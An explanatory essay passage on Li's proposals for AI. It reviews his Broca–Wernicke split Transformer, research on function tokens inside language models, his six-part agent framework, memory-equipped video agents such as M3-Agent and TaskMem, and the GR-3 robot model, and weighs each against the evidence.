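Li proposes two ways to add to large models rather than replace them. He would like future models to divide up language as he thinks the brain does, with one part for meaning and another for putting it into words. This remains an idea, and most neuroscientists no longer accept the view of the brain it is based on. He has also proposed a general design for AI agents, in which a large model works with tools, a memory and sometimes a robot body. Agents are now a normal way to use large models.

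### Marr's three levels

Li compares AI with the brain using a scheme from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr thought that one can describe any computing system at three levels, and he explained them with a cash register. Its function is to add up prices. Its algorithm is the procedure it follows, such as adding the units first and carrying the one. Its implementation is the gears or transistors that carry out the procedure. A shopper who adds 27 and 35 by going from 27 to 57 to 62 computes the same function as the cash register, but uses a different algorithm and carries it out with neurons.

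At the Beijing panel, Li said that Transformers mainly imitate people at the level of function, and that their structure is completely different from the brain's at the level of algorithm. In Bit Wise's translation, he then concludes that "we can learn more from the human brain at the functional level". This is puzzling, because he had just said the difference was in the algorithm, so one would expect "algorithm level" here.

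The printed sentence is probably right, though it could be a slip or a translation error. A year earlier, Li told ACM, in English, that he mainly considers inspiration from the brain "at the function level". He seems to mean that models do some of what the brain does and should do more of it. This reading also fits his remark that his view doesn't conflict with large models, because one can add functions to a Transformer without replacing the way it computes.

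His first suggestion to ACM was of this kind. People understand language with the help of vision, so he wanted to train models on pictures and text together, and he expected more progress on this soon. He was right, and the leading models now routinely handle images, but his second suggestion has been less successful.

### A Transformer with two modules

In the 19th century, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke linked different speech problems to damage in different parts of the brain. Patients with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out small words, as in "walk... dog... park". Patients with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. Li told ACM that Broca's area is responsible for grammar and Wernicke's area for the lexicon, or vocabulary. He proposed a new Transformer in which a Wernicke module generates the meaning and a Broca module the wording.

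He expected using two modules to make generation more controllable. Suppose a hospital wants to explain a prescription to a surgeon and to a child. If one network handles everything, asking for simpler words might also change the dose. With two modules, the first could set the content, such as two tablets a day, and the second would vary only the wording.

Li also expected better sample efficiency, meaning the model would need less data to reach a given level of skill. Language combines patterns with vocabulary, and he thought learning them separately would be more efficient. If a language had 50 sentence patterns and 1,000 words that fit all of them, there would be 50,000 combinations but only 1,050 things to learn. The real saving would be much smaller, because ordinary Transformers already generalise across combinations. But models still have plenty of room to improve. A child hears perhaps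 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times as many.

Li called the design very challenging, and he didn't tell ACM how the modules would communicate or how training would keep them separate. His two descriptions of the split also don't quite match. If Wernicke's side holds the lexicon, the choice between "doctor" and "physician" should happen there, but it belongs on Broca's side if that side handles the wording.

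The neuroscience is a bigger problem. Linebarger, Schwartz and Saffran (1983) found that patients whose speech had lost most of its grammar could still tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so the damage had not simply erased their grammar. Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues (2020) scanned healthy people and found that the brain regions responding to sentence structure also responded to word meanings. Some researchers still defend a division of labour. Matchin and Hickok (2020), for example, give part of Broca's area a role in putting words into order for speech, which is closer to Li's "expression" than to grammar as a whole.

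There is better evidence that the brain separates language from thought. Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic or play chess, and the language regions respond little when healthy people do such tasks. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) use this evidence to argue that language models may need separate components for reasoning. In Li's agent design, by contrast, the language model does the reasoning.

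Undivided Transformers have also solved much of the control problem. People routinely ask chatbots to shorten a text, translate it or change its tone, and the chatbots usually succeed. Undivided models have made less progress on sample efficiency. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, limits training text to roughly what a child might hear. The best entries in its first year were undivided Transformers with fairly modest changes. A divided model might still do better, but showing that would require building one.

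### What small words do inside a model

A study from Li's group is relevant to this proposal, although its subject is memory. In *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) asked how a model retrieves what it has learned. They separated function tokens, such as "the", "of" and the full stop, from content tokens, such as "Tokyo", which is close to Li's distinction between grammar and lexicon. For convenience, they counted the 122 most common tokens, which make up 40% of the text, as function tokens.

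The team fed 10,000 documents to Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many "features", often with a recognisable meaning such as "Russia". In a middle layer, the ten most common tokens together activated 76% of the features, and the full stop alone activated 51%. Zhang and colleagues think that function tokens gather the most useful features from the preceding text and so determine what comes next.

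The percentages probably exaggerate the effect. A token is counted as activating a feature if it does so even once, and common tokens have many more chances to do so. The 15 most common tokens make up over a fifth of ordinary text, so they would appear about a million times in this experiment's five million tokens.

The team's direct interventions are more convincing. When asked where Mount Fuji is, the model normally answers "Japan". The researchers changed its internal activity at a single function token, the line break at the end of the prompt. Switching on a "Speak Chinese" feature made it answer "Japan" in Chinese, and switching on a "Russia" feature made it answer "Russia". The researchers could therefore change the answer's language and meaning independently. Li wanted roughly this control from two modules, but they achieved it in a Transformer that has only one. However, these are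 case studies on a handful of prompts, so they don't show how reliable the method is.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two models from scratch, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, and measured the prediction penalty for different kinds of word pair. Predicting a content token after a function token was hardest, with a penalty of 4.27 in the larger model, or a probability of about 1.4% for the right word. Predicting a function token after a content token had a penalty of 1.64, or a probability of about 19%. They conclude that the hard cases drive most of the learning.

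But hard cases aren't always instructive. Thousands of nouns can follow "the", and no amount of training will reveal which one a writer chose. Their own figures also suggest a simpler explanation. Moving from the smaller model to the larger one cut the penalty for content tokens by 0.61, whether they followed function tokens or other content tokens. On this measure, the kind of word the model has to predict matters, but the word before it makes no difference.

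Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested a related idea in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, using older or smaller models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They replaced words in the text before a target word and measured how much worse the model predicted the target. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions hurt prediction more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it never did. Replacing punctuation hurt prediction more in only 1 of 62 comparisons across three models, which is surprising if the full stop is as important as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

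However, they replaced each missing word with a line break, which Zhang and colleagues also count as a function token, so the test may have swapped one function token for another. Dangal and Shakya also increased the attention models paid to function tokens and found no overall benefit. They think these tokens help through the information already gathered in them, which is compatible with the original hypothesis. For now, the hypothesis is plausible and seems to hold better in some models than in others.

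### The agent framework

Li's *General Framework of AI Agents* is about what to build around a model. It has six components: a multimodal language model, tools, memory, a multimodal encoder, a multimodal decoder and an action decoder. Suppose that a woman holds up an empty packet of tablets to a home robot and asks, "Can you get me more of these?" The components might work together like this:

1. The encoder converts her speech and the camera image into numbers that the language model can process.
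2. The language model works out that "these" are the tablets named on the packet and that it needs to find out where she keeps them.
3. It searches its memory and finds that she put a new packet in the hall cupboard last week.
4. It uses a tool, her calendar, to check when she should take the next tablet.
5. The multimodal decoder produces a spoken reply, telling her that the robot will fetch the packet and that the next tablet is due at six.
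6. The action decoder converts the plan into movements of the wheels and arm.

The camera then supplies a new image, and the process repeats until she has the tablets. A software agent works in much the same way, but its actions are clicks and keystrokes.

Reinforcement learning would reward the robot whenever the woman ends up with the right packet, so it could learn to search its memory before wandering around. It can also teach an agent when to ask for help. In AGILE, an earlier framework from Li's group that Lin described as the basis for their later agents, a language model can consult a human expert, but doing so reduces its reward. If a right answer earns 1 point, asking subtracts 0.3 and the expert is always right, the agent should ask whenever its own chance of being right is below 70%.

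Li's framework mostly organises what people were already building. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) has a similar scheme of three modules (perception, planning and action), with memory inside the planning module. Li argues that software agents and robots have become similar enough for one framework to cover both.

Li's comparison between agents and the brain is clearest for memory. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, likens the knowledge in a model's parameters to the neocortex, which holds stable general knowledge, and a separate store of particular events to the hippocampus. In Marr's terms, these are similarities of function. The hippocampus stores an event by changing the connections between neurons, while an agent can write it to a database.

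Agents in this framework are task-oriented by definition, so they could greatly extend the range of tasks AI can do. But they don't obviously bring AI closer to what Li calls life phenomena, such as emotion and free will.

### Giving an agent a memory

Li's group has put the most work into the memory component. *Seeing, Listening, Remembering, and Reasoning* (Long, He and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, describes the group's M3-Agent, a system that watches video and answers questions about it later. As it watches, it stores episodic memories of particular events, such as "he left his glasses on the fridge", and semantic memories, which are general facts it infers from those events, such as "he often loses his glasses". It organises both around people and objects, so that it can connect a face seen on Monday with a voice heard on Thursday. When asked a question,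 it searches these memories several times, reasoning between searches.

The test included 100 videos filmed from a robot's point of view and 920 from the web. Some questions are about facts and others about people. One question is what a father thinks leaving the head on a shrimp symbolises, and the answer Long and colleagues accept is a complete beginning and ending. M3-Agent beat the strongest alternative, which combined Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, by 6.7 percentage points on the robot videos and 7.7 on the web videos. Removing its semantic memories lowered its scores by about 17 and 19 points, so much of its performance depended on the general facts it had stored.

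M3-Agent was still wrong most of the time, scoring 30.7% on the robot videos and 48.9% on the web videos, according to a table in *Advancing Multimodal Agent Reasoning with Long-Term Neuro-Symbolic Memory* (2026). That paper introduces a rival, NS-Mem, which adds symbolic structure to the memory and does better on reasoning questions. M3-Agent retrieves memories only by how similar their numerical representations are to the query.

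An agent also has to decide what to remember, since nobody can predict every question it will be asked. *Task-Focused Memorization for Multimodal Agents* (Zou, He and colleagues, 2026), which Li co-authored, describes a system for this called TaskMem. It first learns to record events accurately. After deployment, it uses its recent tasks to learn which details to keep. For example, a robot often asked about lost keys should learn to notice where people put them.

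The agent had to answer from memory, without going back to the video. On EgoLife, a collection of first-person recordings of daily life, TaskMem got 45.4% right, against 38.4% for the same base model without the extra training. It gained 6.3 and 5.3 points on two other tests. Zou and colleagues also report that M3-Agent, a specialised system, got only 21.8% on EgoLife, far below the newer base model with no special training. This shows how quickly a specialised system can fall behind, and it supports Zhang Hongjiang's remark at the panel about general models displacing specialised ones, although memory training still helped the newer model.

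The form of the memories matters too. *What Should Embodied Agents Remember* (2026) compared ways for an agent to store what its camera sees. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, agents completed 39% of tasks with no stored descriptions, 56–60% with written descriptions and 70% with the camera images themselves. Agents could solve every task when given the relevant facts as text, so the written descriptions must have left out details that later mattered. With another model, GLM 5.3 Flash, images alone were no better than the longest descriptions. On the whole, this favours Li's choice of a multimodal model over one that reads captions.

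### Acting in the physical world

In 2025 ByteDance Seed published the *GR-3 Technical Report*, by Cheang, Chen, Cui and colleagues, which Li lists among his papers. It describes GR-3, a robot model with about 4 billion parameters. One part of the model processes camera images and a written instruction, and another produces a short sequence of arm movements, much like the action decoder in Li's framework. In tests on picking up objects, clearing a table and hanging up clothes, GR-3 outperformed π0, a leading robot model from the American company Physical Intelligence.

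GR-3 only partly matches the framework. It learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, without the reinforcement learning that Li considers a key feature of agents, and it lacks a long-term memory like M3-Agent's.

The GR-3 work does offer some evidence on sample efficiency. People wearing virtual-reality headsets demonstrated how to handle objects that GR-3 had not seen in its robot training. With about ten demonstrations per object, its success rate rose from under 60% to over 80%. That is few demonstrations, but GR-3 had already learned from a large body of web images, text and robot recordings. A two-year-old also needs very few demonstrations to pick up a new toy, with only two years of prior experience.
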